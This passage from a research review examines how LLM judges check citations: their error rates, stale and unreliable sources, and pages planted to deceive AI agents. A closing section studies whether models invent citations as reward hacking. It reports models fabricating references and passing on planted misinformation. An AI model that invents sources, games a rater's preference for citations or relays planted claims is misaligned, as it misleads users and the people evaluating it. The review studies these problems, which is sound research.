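The mix of good and bad citations also changes whether a judge with fixed error rates looks strict or lenient. When 20 of 100 citations are good, the judge passes 24, and two thirds of its mistakes are false acceptances. When 80 are good, it passes 66, and eight ninths of its mistakes are false rejections.

The two studies also report errors differently. Leung and colleagues emphasise the share of good citations that a judge rejects, while Hwang and colleagues report the share of disagreements in which the judge was more lenient. By Hwang and colleagues' measure, GPT-5.4-mini was also lenient on the Deep-Research Citation Benchmark, where 77% of its mistakes were false acceptances, compared with 18% for GPT-OSS-120B.

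This does not explain the whole difference. Hwang and colleagues' judge passed about 21 claims that the researchers failed, and the researchers failed at most about 76 of the 80 claims. The judge's false acceptance rate was therefore above 25%, compared with 14% for GPT-5.4-mini.

The type of error probably matters as well. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered real legal citations in several ways and had 14 model configurations check them. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When only the page number was changed, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs. The wrong page usually discusses the same dispute, so the topic still matches.

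In one example, an opinion quotes a case on the need to analyse statements in context, but the altered citation leads to a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed to the page a sentence about context that isn't there. For about two thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 missed, its explanation included a false statement that the page expressly supported the claim. A person who reads only the explanation would have no reason to doubt the verdict.

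Most of the planted errors in the Deep-Research Citation Benchmark make the claim conflict with its source. Selvam and Ghosh (2026) also found in *Eval-Pair Matrix* that judges catch most contradictions. They secretly changed a key fact in the passages given to a model, then had judges check its answer against the original passages. The judges caught about 85% of the answers that gave the false fact alone, but only 67% of those that also gave the true one.

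In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a judge that checked for wrong or invented legal citations agreed with three lawyers in 91% of cases. It never flagged a citation that the lawyers accepted, so every disagreement was an error it missed.

The studies also used different prompts and evidence. Leung and colleagues told the judge to compare specific facts, numbers and dates, and to fail anything missing or unverifiable. With ForceBench's ordinary prompt, the judge only had to decide whether the passage supported the claim. In Hwang and colleagues' study, the judge had to list and check all the claims in a section of a report. The researchers saw one claim at a time, so they may have been more careful.

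The amount of the source a judge sees can matter even more. In the clinical study, quotations fully supported only 37.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims. Zhang and colleagues then searched the rest of the guideline sections the model had read and found the missing details for many of the other claims, which raised the share to 85.1%. A judge that sees only a short quotation can therefore have good reason to reject a claim even though the full source supports it.

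ForceBench also differs from the other two studies because it scores pairs of claims. With a two-level score, a judge succeeds on a pair only if it passes the supported claim and rejects the overstated one. If GPT-OSS-120B made mistakes at the rates in the table above, and independently for each claim, it would fail on about 48% of pairs, almost entirely because it rejects supported claims. GPT-5.4-mini would fail on about 30%. A violation rate of 47.2% could therefore come from a strict judge as easily as from a lenient one, so ForceBench is weaker evidence of leniency than it first appears.

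In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule for whole reports. They inserted one flaw into a report and counted a judge as correct only if it scored the original strictly higher. Across 200 pairs, the best judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, was correct 47.5% of the time. The flaws included irrelevance and poor expression as well as factual errors. A single flaw in a long report may also be too small to change the overall score.

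Finally, a judge can seem too strict because the labels are incomplete. Selvam and Ghosh's automatic labels recorded only whether an answer had adopted the planted error, but the judges were looking for any error. When the researchers reviewed 25 apparent false alarms by hand, they found no genuine ones. Some of the answers contained a different factual error, some had the wrong label, and others were unclear.

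### Stricter prompts and smaller pieces

ForceBench suggests an easy fix, which is to ask the judge directly about the strength of the claim. Its paired score, however, doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections, so it can't show whether the new prompt also makes a judge reject more good citations. Verma measured both. His stricter prompt told the models to check that quoted words appeared on the cited page, and not to accept a page just because it was on topic. These are the results for four of the configurations on court opinions:

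| Judge | Wrong pages caught | Good citations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38% → 66% | 11% → 23% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 60% → 73% | 13% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% → 78% | 12% → 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% → 52% | 4% → 5% |

With the stricter prompt, every model caught more errors but also rejected more good citations. Whether the prompt is worth using depends on how common errors are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations point to the wrong page. GPT-4.1 would catch about 14 more of them with the stricter prompt, but wrongly reject about 109 more good citations. Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about 7 more errors and wrongly reject about 10 more good ones, but it would still miss nearly half of the errors.

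Another option is to give the judge less text at a time. In *Time to REFLECT*, having judges score short passages instead of whole reports raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. Shorter passages helped most with local problems such as omitted evidence. Judges that read the whole report were better at noticing when it had drifted from the question.

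### Panels of judges

Developers might combine several judges and go with the majority, which Leung and colleagues suggest as a way to reduce noise. Judges do disagree about the same answers. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of open biomedical questions, one judge found that 15.9% of the citations to real papers did not support their claims, and another found 10.6%.

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, from July 2026, found a wider range. Five judges checked the same outputs and marked between about 3% and about 18% of the citations as unsupported. The researchers also tested the judges on 208 scientific claims with human labels. The most lenient judge, a small model called AttrScore-3B, rejected 10% of the supported claims and passed 46% of the unsupported ones. GPT-4o rejected 54% of the supported claims and passed 8% of the unsupported ones.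 Whether a study finds judges too strict or too lenient therefore depends partly on which judge it uses.

Three of the five judges mostly agreed on which citations were good but not on which were bad. When one of them flagged a citation, another passed it 60% to 80% of the time.

A majority vote helps if the judges make different mistakes. If each of three judges independently accepts 30% of bad citations, the majority accepts only 22%. But if the same citations mislead all three, the majority still accepts 30%. Voting can also make an error more common if each judge makes it more than half the time. If each judge independently rejects 60% of good citations, the majority rejects 65%. The scientific synthesis study similarly objects that a panel's verdict is still an average of the judges' own thresholds, and nothing ties those thresholds to a correct standard.

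Developers might also use judges from several companies to prevent a model from favouring its own answers. Selvam and Ghosh found little sign of such favouritism in catching errors. A model caught planted errors in its own answers about as often as the other two models did in those same answers, with a difference of half a percentage point. Using judges from several companies might still help for other reasons, but they could all miss the same overstatements.

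### Anchoring the judge to human labels

The researchers behind the scientific synthesis study propose setting the threshold with human labels. People first collect citations that they know to be bad, and the judge gives each a score for how likely the page is to support the claim. For a target catch rate t and n bad citations, the threshold is the kth lowest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)t⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 bad citations and a target of 90%, k is 90. The system then flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th lowest of those scores.

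This works because a new bad citation, if it resembles the old ones, is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible positions among their scores. In 90 of these positions, its score is at or below the threshold. The method, known as conformal prediction, can reach the same catch rate with a poor judge, but a poor judge flags more good citations, which people then have to review.

The guarantee depends on new bad citations resembling the ones used to set the threshold. The researchers set it with easy cases, in which the passage came from the right paper but did not answer the question. The judge gave these an average score of 0.20. They then applied the threshold to scientific claims that people had labelled as unsupported. These were harder to spot, with an average score of 0.50, and a threshold meant to catch 90% of bad citations caught only 37% of them. Thresholds meant to catch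 94% and 98% caught 44% and 61%.

Resetting the threshold with harder examples restores the guarantee but requires more human review. For overstatement, people would need to label citations where the page is relevant but supports only a slightly weaker claim. They would also need to keep updating the examples, because a model trained against the judge could start making errors unlike those used to set the threshold.

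## What if the sources are unreliable or out of date?

Even a judge that never misreads a page will pass an error that the page also contains. When a user asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that it makes dizziness, fatigue and fainting more likely and raises the risk of bleeding, bruising or soreness. It cited a fitness app's marketing blog, which contains almost the same sentence, so the citation passes. The advice may well be right, but the verdict would be the same if the blog's writer had made it up, because the judge only compares the sentence with the page.

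### Scoring the source as well as the sentence

The blood donation example comes from CiteTrace, a dataset that Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, built to score the choice of source separately from the use made of it. They took 400 questions from each of 28 Stack Exchange forums, 11,200 in total. They chose forums where a good answer requires expertise and where companies have an interest in the answer. Ten search-based models from five companies answered every question during 15 days in March and April 2026. The answers contained about 1.27 million citations, of which the researchers could evaluate 761,495. GPT-4o-mini did the judging, and each citation got three scores from 1 to 5:

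- **Purpose** depends on whether the page's aim fits the question. A promotional page is a poor fit for a factual question.
- **Suitability** depends on the page's subject and type of publisher. A forum scores 5 on programming but 1 on medicine.
- **Fidelity** depends on whether the page supports the sentence that cites it.

A score of 1 or 2 counts as a failure. Across all models, 30.6% of citations failed on fidelity, 27.1% on suitability and 5.1% on purpose. Suitability failures were more common on pages about medicine, law and finance (38.3%) than on pages about other subjects (21.1%).

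The fidelity scale gives an overstated claim a 4 and a claim that contradicts its source a 3, so neither counts as a failure. These two groups make up another 8.2% of citations, and only 61.2% of citations had full support. The suitability score doesn't depend on the question or on whether the page is accurate, so a leading cardiologist's blog post about the heart scores 1 and a government health page with an error scores 5.

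About a fifth of all citations (19.8%) failed on suitability alone. A judge that checks only fidelity would pass them, and they would make up more than a quarter of the citations it passed.

These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures | Citations to official sources | Citations to blogs and social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 41.8% | 5.3% |
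| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 12.8% | 31.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 11.8% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 42.6% | 24.6% | 19.3% | 26.0% |

A judge that checks only fidelity would score Claude Haiku 4.5 well above GPT-5, and one that rewards official sources would score GPT-5 well above Claude Haiku 4.5. If the two kinds of failure are independent within each model, about 61% of Claude Haiku 4.5's citations and 53% of GPT-5's would pass both tests. The trade-off that Seo and colleagues describe between fidelity and suitability comes mostly from the contrast between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Gemini 3 Flash does badly on both measures.

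More careful writing does not seem to improve the choice of sources. Perplexity's reasoning model had far fewer fidelity failures than its standard one (18.0% against 34.1%), but slightly more suitability failures (31.5% against 30.0%).

### How far to trust these rates

GPT-5's high rate of fidelity failures may partly reflect a strict judge. In one answer, GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with COVID-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge gave this the lowest fidelity score because the page does not contain the figure. But the page gives estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, from which a reader can calculate that about 0.6% of infected people died and 99.4% did not. The figure would pass under the standard that Rashkin and colleagues proposed, which accepts simple inferences like this one.

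The judge also received different amounts of text for different companies. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, it received two sentences around each citation marker, while for Anthropic and Google it received the passage that the company's own software had linked to the source. Two sentences can include a statement that the citation was not meant to cover. But this can't explain the whole gap, because Google's models had a failure rate of 31.9% even when the judge received only the linked passages.

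Seo and colleagues could not retrieve the pages for 36.8% of the citations. Forums and blogs blocked them most often, and because these are often unsuitable sources, the researchers call their failure rates lower bounds. But they also had trouble retrieving PDFs, many of them official documents or research papers, and leaving those out makes the sources look less suitable than they are. The true failure rates could therefore be higher or lower. GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on samples of 200 (kappas of 0.79 to 0.88), but the researchers caution that another judge might give different absolute rates.

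According to the paper's abstract, up to 96% of users meet at least one misleading citation, while the main text gives a figure of up to 90%. Neither figure counts users. The results by model are the share of answers with at least one citation that failed on any of the three scores, ranging from 71.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96.1% for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning. This share also depends on how many citations an answer has. Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations failed about as often as Claude Haiku 4.5's, but it averaged 12.7 citations per answer compared with Haiku's 5.3, and 89.5% of its answers had a failure.

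### Several pages with one origin

Requiring several sources to agree may not catch an error, because pages often copy each other. Suppose a blogger gets the opening year of a bridge wrong. A travel site copies the date, an encyclopedia cites the travel site, and the blogger later links to the encyclopedia as proof, which makes the sourcing circular. A judge that retrieves all three pages finds three sources that agree, although the date came from one person.

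Suppose that a page is four times as likely to contain a claim if the claim is true as if it is false. With n independent pages,

odds that the claim is true = starting odds × 4ⁿ.

If a claim starts out equally likely to be true or false and one supporting page raises its probability to 80%, three independent pages of the same strength raise it to 98%. But if two of the three pages copied the other, the probability stays at 80%, and a judge that treats them as independent would be far too confident.

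*Attacks by Content* notes that misleading documents from different sites tend to cluster, so a false claim can easily appear to have several confirmations. To count only independent sources, a judge would have to trace where each page got its information, for example by following its references or looking for shared wording. But copied pages often have no references, and a writer can reword a borrowed claim.

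### Pages planted for machines

Someone can also publish a false page for an AI system to find. *Attacks by Content* cites a case from early 2025, when resellers were asking up to $9,000 for a scarce graphics card. People posted fake eBay listings to trick automated buyers and included text warning human shoppers away. The targets were shopping bots, but a retrieval-grounded judge has the same weakness. Security filters that look for hidden instructions would not catch this kind of page, because it contains only false information.

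The same paper reports a simulation of this problem with 19 models and 60 invented cases on subjects such as health, finance, law and charity. Each model had retrieved a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. In some runs, it also saw a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of the source, or both. The table shows how often the models passed the document on:

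| Extra information | Average of 19 models | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 90% | 62% |
| Refutation | 39% | 45% | 15% |
| Source warning | 15% | 25% | 2% |
| Both | 5% | 7% | 0% |

Knowing about the source helped more than seeing a refutation. However, every document in the test was misleading and every warning was justified, so the results don't show how often a mistaken warning would make a model reject a good source. The test also used older models and had them decide what to put in a summary, which is a different task from judging a claim.

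### When a true claim expires

A source that was accurate when it was written can mislead once the facts change. For four decades, US courts deferred to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, under a doctrine called Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended it in 2024. An answer that describes the doctrine as current law can still cite many sound legal pages from before the ruling as support.

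An older page on Chevron gives no sign that the law has since changed, whereas in overstatement about time, the page shows its limits with a phrase such as "as of 2019". If the Chevron page also has no date, a judge can't tell that it is old. A search engine may rank the old page above a newer correction because other sites have linked to it for years. The judge may then reject a correct new claim because the pages it retrieved all give the old rule. An up-to-date answer then scores worse than a stale one, and a model trained on the scores would learn to give the stale answer.

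Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how strongly outdated evidence affects models' answers. Their benchmark has 317 cases in medicine, law, software and online platforms' policies where the correct answer has changed. They took the questions each model answered correctly without documents, then showed it a document that supported the old answer. This overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When they also told the models to follow the document over their own knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. A newer and stronger model, GPT-5.5, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing one outdated document.

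These models were writing answers rather than judging them, so judges may behave differently. But a judge's prompt usually includes an instruction to rely on the evidence and ignore prior knowledge, which is similar to the instruction that made these models more vulnerable.

Choosing only official sources does not help here. All the outdated documents in this benchmark drew on official sources, many of which would get the highest suitability rating in CiteTrace.

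### Do judges notice that a document has been replaced?

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested judges directly. They used 48 technical standards for the internet that newer standards had replaced, because the publisher keeps an exact record of the replacements. Each question asked which document specified something on a given date. For each replacement, the researchers wrote one wrong answer and three correct ones:

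- The wrong answer cites the old standard for a date after its replacement.
- One correct answer cites the new standard for the same date.
- Another cites the old standard, but for a date before the new one existed.
- The last cites a different old standard, which a newer one has amended but not replaced.

The correct answers help identify judges that simply distrust old documents. In a pilot, the model Qwen 2.5 32B rejected 42 of the 48 wrong answers, but it also rejected 43 of the 48 correct answers about earlier dates.

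The judges also had to choose a reason for each objection from a list that included "replaced", "content error" and "unsupported". Shah and colleagues counted a wrong answer as caught only if the judge named the cited document and gave "replaced" as the reason. This rule can change the results considerably. In one pilot test, where Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citations, it objected to all 24 wrong answers but gave the right reason for only 11. In the main study, three of the four judges objected to about two in five of the correct answers that cited the new standard, but never on the grounds that the standard was out of date.

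In the main study, the judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and the new standard, without any sentences that mentioned the replacement. In most tests, they also saw a line from a record of which standards were still in force. When the record was correct, every judge caught at least 47 of the 48 wrong answers. A simple program that looks up the cited standard in the record would have caught all 48.

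The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 wrong answers citing them each judge caught, depending on how the record was presented:

| Judge | No record, texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled as an unverified note | With a warning that it is incomplete |
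|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the faulty record than with no record. The judges also raised no objection of any kind to most of the errors they missed. Under the "in force" label, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Gemma raised none to any of the answers they missed, and Claude raised none to 13 of its 15. Even with the literally true wording "no replacement recorded", the judges missed most of the errors.

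Three judges regained most of their catches when warned about the record, but false alarms also returned. Of the 48 standards that had only been amended, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none when it saw the "in force" label and 8 when it saw the warning, the same number as with no record. The judges seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, when ideally they would weigh both. When the researchers added "the record and the evidence disagree" to the list of reasons, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 wrong answers, but no other judge used it for more than three.

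The results with texts alone may also overstate the judges' ability. New internet standards often reuse the title and much of the abstract of the standard they replace, and the judges seem to have relied on this resemblance. They caught between 29 and 33 of the 33 replacements with nearly identical titles, but between 2 and 13 of the 15 with different titles. They may therefore do worse with documents such as contract amendments, which may look nothing like the original contract.

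An ordinary citation judge is at an even greater disadvantage because it usually sees only the cited page. In the pilot, Claude Opus 4.5's catch rate was 71 percentage points higher than its false alarm rate on earlier dates when it saw both documents, but only 25 points higher when it saw just the cited one.

The study covers one collection of documents. Shah and colleagues repeated the deletions with a second random selection, and every judge again caught fewer errors with the faulty record. However, the two selections overlap, so the finding is based on 36 different replacements.

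### Checking dates

Showing a model the relevant dates is not enough. Ahmed and colleagues tested models on 50 of their cases, giving them the same old evidence but dating the question either before or after the evidence expired. The models' answers changed little. When the prompt included the date the evidence stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly from the old answer to the new one in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in at least 47. Smaller models improved less.

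The date a rule or fact expired is therefore the useful information, but it is rarely on the old page. Someone has to record it, and such records have gaps like the ones Shah and colleagues created.

Search systems can instead rank newer pages higher. With this change, the share of correct answers that old evidence overturned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in tests with one current and two outdated documents. The gain was small when the documents had no dates, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top. A page published yesterday can also repeat an old rule, and a question about the law in 2010 may need a page from 2010.

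### Checking who published a page

The simulation in *Attacks by Content* suggests that judges would benefit from knowing more about their sources. A media background check summarises who owns and funds a news outlet, its political leaning and any fact-checks it has failed. In *MEDIAREF*, Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026) studied whether language models can write these checks. The MediaRef collection contains 21,921 web documents about 200 outlets, which a model can use when writing a check.

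The models' background checks were weak compared with ones from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website where volunteers assess news outlets. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, matched only 28.3% of the facts without MediaRef and 29.9% with it, while its error rate rose from 8.3% to 9.0%. The source warnings in the simulation were written for each case in advance, so automatically written ones would probably give less protection.

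Background checks can also go out of date. The prompt required models to add new information without deleting anything, so outdated statements stayed in. One check on a Boston television station first listed no failed fact-checks, then added that a series on media bias had cited the station for distorting facts.

A stricter approach is to exclude sources with a poor reputation before the judge sees them. Trinh, Nguyen and Hy (2025), in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking*, built a fact-checking system that does this with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. It drops outlets with a "mixed" or lower rating for factual reporting. It also drops outlets rated "left" or "right", even if their reporting is accurate, and keeps only those closer to the centre or rated "pro-science". For sites without a rating, it uses signs such as the site's age and whether its address ends in .edu, .gov or .org. A .org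 address is weak evidence, since anyone can register one.

The system outperformed all four comparison methods in five of seven tests. But it also wrote several queries per claim and read full pages, and the researchers did not test it without the filter, so how much the filter helped is unknown.

### What a reputation list leaves out

The filter kept more than 86% of links on two datasets, but only 9.6% on the simpler claims in a third, HoVer. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the sources were unreliable. Poor coverage could be another reason, since Media Bias/Fact Check, as they acknowledge, rates few international or specialist sources.

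Losing so many links does most harm to claims that few pages cover. As an illustration, suppose each page that supports a true claim has a 9.6% chance of surviving the filter, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n pages survives is

1 − 0.904ⁿ.

This is about 64% with ten supporting pages. With two, it is 18%, so a judge that requires support would usually reject the claim.

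Local news is the clearest example. Nichols and colleagues' sample for human review included background checks on 34 local outlets. On a scale from 0 to 3, 71% of these checks scored 1 or lower for how much they helped a reader assess the outlet's credibility. One check on *The Jackson Sun* noted that there was no public record of the newspaper failing a fact-check, which would also be true if nobody had ever checked it. A filter that excludes every outlet without a known record may remove the only report of a town council's vote, but a filter that accepts them all also lets in a site that someone set up last week to plant a false story.

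Reputation can reflect prejudice as well as accuracy. *Attacks by Content* cites research in which journalists rated claims from male sources as more credible than those from female sources, and warns that automated checks could repeat such biases and exclude marginalised groups. Relying on official bodies causes a similar problem when official advice is wrong, because the people who first point out the error may have no official standing.

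A judge can avoid some of this by keeping low-rated sources and reporting their suitability separately from whether they support the claim. The standard can also vary by subject. In CiteTrace, for example, a forum counts as an excellent source on programming. A developer could also accept an unrated source whenever an independent source agrees with it. That would help against planted pages, but a true story that only one local newspaper covered would still fail the check.

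## Do models invent citations because looking sourced is rewarded?

Models sometimes cite works that do not exist, giving an author, title, journal and year. A judge that tries to open the source can catch this, but a reader or automatic scorer that only checks whether an answer has citations will treat the fabricated one like any other.

A model may invent a citation because it can't remember a suitable work and so writes something that resembles one. It may also do so because training rewarded answers for looking sourced. That would be a form of reward hacking, and making the model larger might not fix it. This second explanation holds only if the people or programs that rate answers favour citations without checking them.

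### Do raters favour citations they haven't checked?

Search Arena is a public website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous search-based chatbots, and vote for the better one. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 of these votes with a statistical model that predicts the winner from the differences between the two answers. Answers with more citations tended to win. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so an answer one unit ahead on the standardised scale would beat an otherwise equal one about 55% of the time.

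For about 800 conversations, they also had a language model check whether each cited page supported its claim. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. Voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. These are only correlations. If the checking model mislabelled some supporting citations as irrelevant, the two coefficients would also be closer than they should be.

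Two experiments provide stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned who saw citations. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine subjects, such as gun control and vaccines. Adding reference links made people trust the answers more and more willing to share them. Broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. When each subject was analyzed separately, only three of the nine showed a significant effect from adding links.

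In the other experiment, reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rated their trust in each answer. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For part of the group, the links were taken at random from other participants' questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one. Random links earned less trust than valid ones, unlike in Li and Aral's experiment. This may be because a link from someone else's question can look out of place as soon as its address appears.

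Participants could see a link's address by moving the cursor over it, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Those who checked a random link trusted the answer no more than people trusted answers without citations.

Citation counts seem to sway experts less. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar voting site where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, the number of citations had a weaker effect, and voters preferred citations that fitted the text. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 SciArena votes while holding features such as length constant. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points when its lead in citations grew by one standard deviation, and rose by 1.8 points when it drew on more varied sources. With variety held constant, a higher count largely means citing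 the same sources again, so the fall doesn't show that researchers dislike well-sourced answers.

*OmniScientist* (2025) describes the opposite pattern in votes on literature reviews. Answers with more citations consistently did better, even when they barely discussed the works they cited, and answers that cited fewer but more important works often lost. More thorough answers probably also had more citations, which could partly explain this result.

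Developers often use language models in place of human raters. Hou and colleagues tested four such models, which saw the answers and reference lists but could not open the sources. In 169 pairs of answers, they damaged one answer's reference list and left its text alone. Shuffling the words of the titles or changing the publication years made the models 6 to 20 points less likely to prefer that answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title led to the wrong page, made them only 2 to 4 points less likely to prefer it. The models noticed how the references looked but had little means of telling whether they led to the right work. They also penalised a wrong year in the past more than an impossible year in the future.

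### Testing the explanation on 900 questions

These studies show that models are plausibly rewarded for looking sourced, but not that this reward causes them to invent citations. Zain Naboulsi investigated whether it does in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026). Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and planned analysis before collecting any data.

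The study has 900 questions, 300 each on US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. In each field, 100 questions can be supported by well-known works that a good model should remember. Another 100 have a relevant work, but only 2 to 49 other works have cited it. Naboulsi wrote the last 100 so that no real work fits, which means any citation offered in support must be wrong.

The obscure questions matter most to the argument. A model is unlikely to remember a suitable work for them, just as it can't for unanswerable questions, but one does exist, so an invented reference is more believable. Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply on these questions if post-training had taught models to look sourced.

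Naboulsi tested four versions of each of three openly available models. One was the base version, trained mainly to continue text, and the other three were post-trained. The first post-trained version had learned by imitating example answers, the second had also learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and the third was the final release. Each version answered every question from memory four times, once with the question alone and once with each of three added instructions, for a total of 43,200 answers. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation, and as clean if it cited nothing.

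### What post-training changed

On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final releases. These figures cover only the obscure questions, though the paper's abstract presents them as the overall rise. The share also rose steeply on the other two kinds of question.

The base models' low rate does not mean that they were careful, because they seldom cited anything. Dividing the share of answers with an invented citation by the share with any citation gives a rough rate of fabrication among the answers that cite. The table shows how each figure changed from the base version to the final release, across all questions and prompts:

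| Model | Answers with any citation | Answers with an invented citation | Invented, among answers that cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 5% → 76% | 3% → 49% | 62% → 63% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 21% → 80% | 9% → 53% | 44% → 65% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 19% → 84% | 9% → 41% | 48% → 48% |

For two of the three models, an answer with citations was about as likely to contain an invented one before post-training as after it. The main change was that these models cited more often. The comparison is crude, since the versions before and after post-training may have cited on different questions, but it suggests that post-training taught these models to cite more without giving them the knowledge to do it accurately.

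The reward explanation also doesn't fully fit the timing of the rise. The share of answers with an invented citation grew by about 20 to 31 percentage points in the first stage of post-training, when the models were imitating examples and nobody was scoring their answers. It grew by another 12 to 16 points when they learned from preferences, and hardly at all after that. A preference for answers that look sourced could directly explain the second increase, but it could explain the first only if it had already influenced the choice of examples.

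### The prediction that failed

With each stage of training, the odds of an invented citation grew 1.09 times as fast on obscure questions as on well-known ones. The 95% confidence interval (0.98 to 1.21) includes 1, so the data don't clearly show that fabrication rose faster on obscure questions. The odds grew more slowly on unanswerable questions, perhaps because fabrication there was already high.

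A failed prediction can also mean that a study was too small. Naboulsi registered 23 model versions but tested only 12 for lack of computing resources, and noticed after seeing the result that this had reduced the study's power. With 12 versions, the study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi then added three of the missing versions, under a rule fixed before those versions had answered anything, which raised the chance to 83%. The ratio fell to 0.93, slightly opposite to the predicted direction.

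That is moderately good evidence against the prediction, but it is not decisive, because the study corrects for running several tests and had only a 69% chance of detecting the effect at its strictest threshold.

### Asking for citations

The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. When the prompt asked for at least two academic citations, the post-trained models' fabrication rate rose by 39.5 points, from 34.2% to 73.7%. The base models' rate fell by 8.3 points, from 9.0% to 0.8%, mostly because they stopped citing. These two changes differ by 47.8 points, and the difference was larger than 42 points in all three subject areas.

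The fall among base models did not hold up when Naboulsi added the three extra versions. One of them, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when asked for citations, much as a post-trained model would. The difference between base and post-trained models shrank to 41.5 points, but the rise among post-trained models barely changed.

A request for citations might also lead to longer answers, which have more room for invented references. To test this, another prompt asked for at least three substantial paragraphs and did not mention sources. Post-trained models fabricated more often when asked for citations than when asked for length, so longer answers alone don't explain the effect of requesting citations. The difference was 28.4 points in the analysis corrected for errors in the database checks and 12.6 in the analysis exactly as registered.

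However, a simpler explanation is that post-training teaches models to do what users ask. A model that is asked for two references and remembers none can comply only by inventing them, even if it was never rewarded for looking sourced. The length prompt does not rule this out, because it tests only whether length matters.

The results from the remaining prompt, which told the models to admit uncertainty instead of guessing at a source, fit this explanation well. Across all 12 versions, fabrication fell from 29.4% to 8.2% on obscure questions and from 55.0% to 13.9% on unanswerable ones, largely because the models cited less often. The models could therefore avoid inventing a reference when they lacked a real one, and a single sentence in the prompt was enough to change what most of them did.

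### Would a simple score reward it?

Naboulsi also built a program that chooses between two answers using only the number of citations, their format, and whether the author names and venues look plausible. Naboulsi trained it on answers from the Tülu models, then used it to compare answers from OLMo's base version and final release. It chose the final release's answer 86% of the time, although that version invents far more citations.

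Nearly all of this preference came from quantity. When the two answers had the same number of citations, the program favoured the final release only 52% of the time, and most of those pairs were ties. So the result doesn't show that convincing journal names or neat formatting would raise an answer's score. The program seems to have learned from which answers came from post-trained models rather than from human ratings. The result shows that a score based on citation counts would be higher for models that fabricate more, but not that any developer trained a model on such a score.

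In a further test, a simple classifier read the internal activations of Tülu 3 8B as it processed citations it had written. Given one invented and one real citation, the classifier ranked the invented one as more likely to be fake about 89% of the time. Question difficulty did not explain this result. The model's activations therefore differ between invented and real citations, but this doesn't establish that the model "knows" which references it has made up. A classifier trained to distinguish true statements from false ones more generally did no better than chance on the citations.

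Naboulsi thinks models may invent citations because looking sourced is rewarded, but considers this unproven. The behaviour fits reward hacking in some respects, but the pattern Naboulsi predicted did not appear, and obedience could explain the rest. Settling the question would require training otherwise identical models with and without a reward for citations and comparing how often they fabricate them.

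### Checking whether a work exists

The study's first method was bad at checking whether a cited work exists, though this sounds easier than checking whether the work supports a sentence. A program looked for each citation in databases of papers and court cases. On a sample of 50 citations, its results matched labels assigned by hand only 46% of the time. Since 44 of the 50 were real, the program failed to confirm a real work in at least 21 of its 27 errors.

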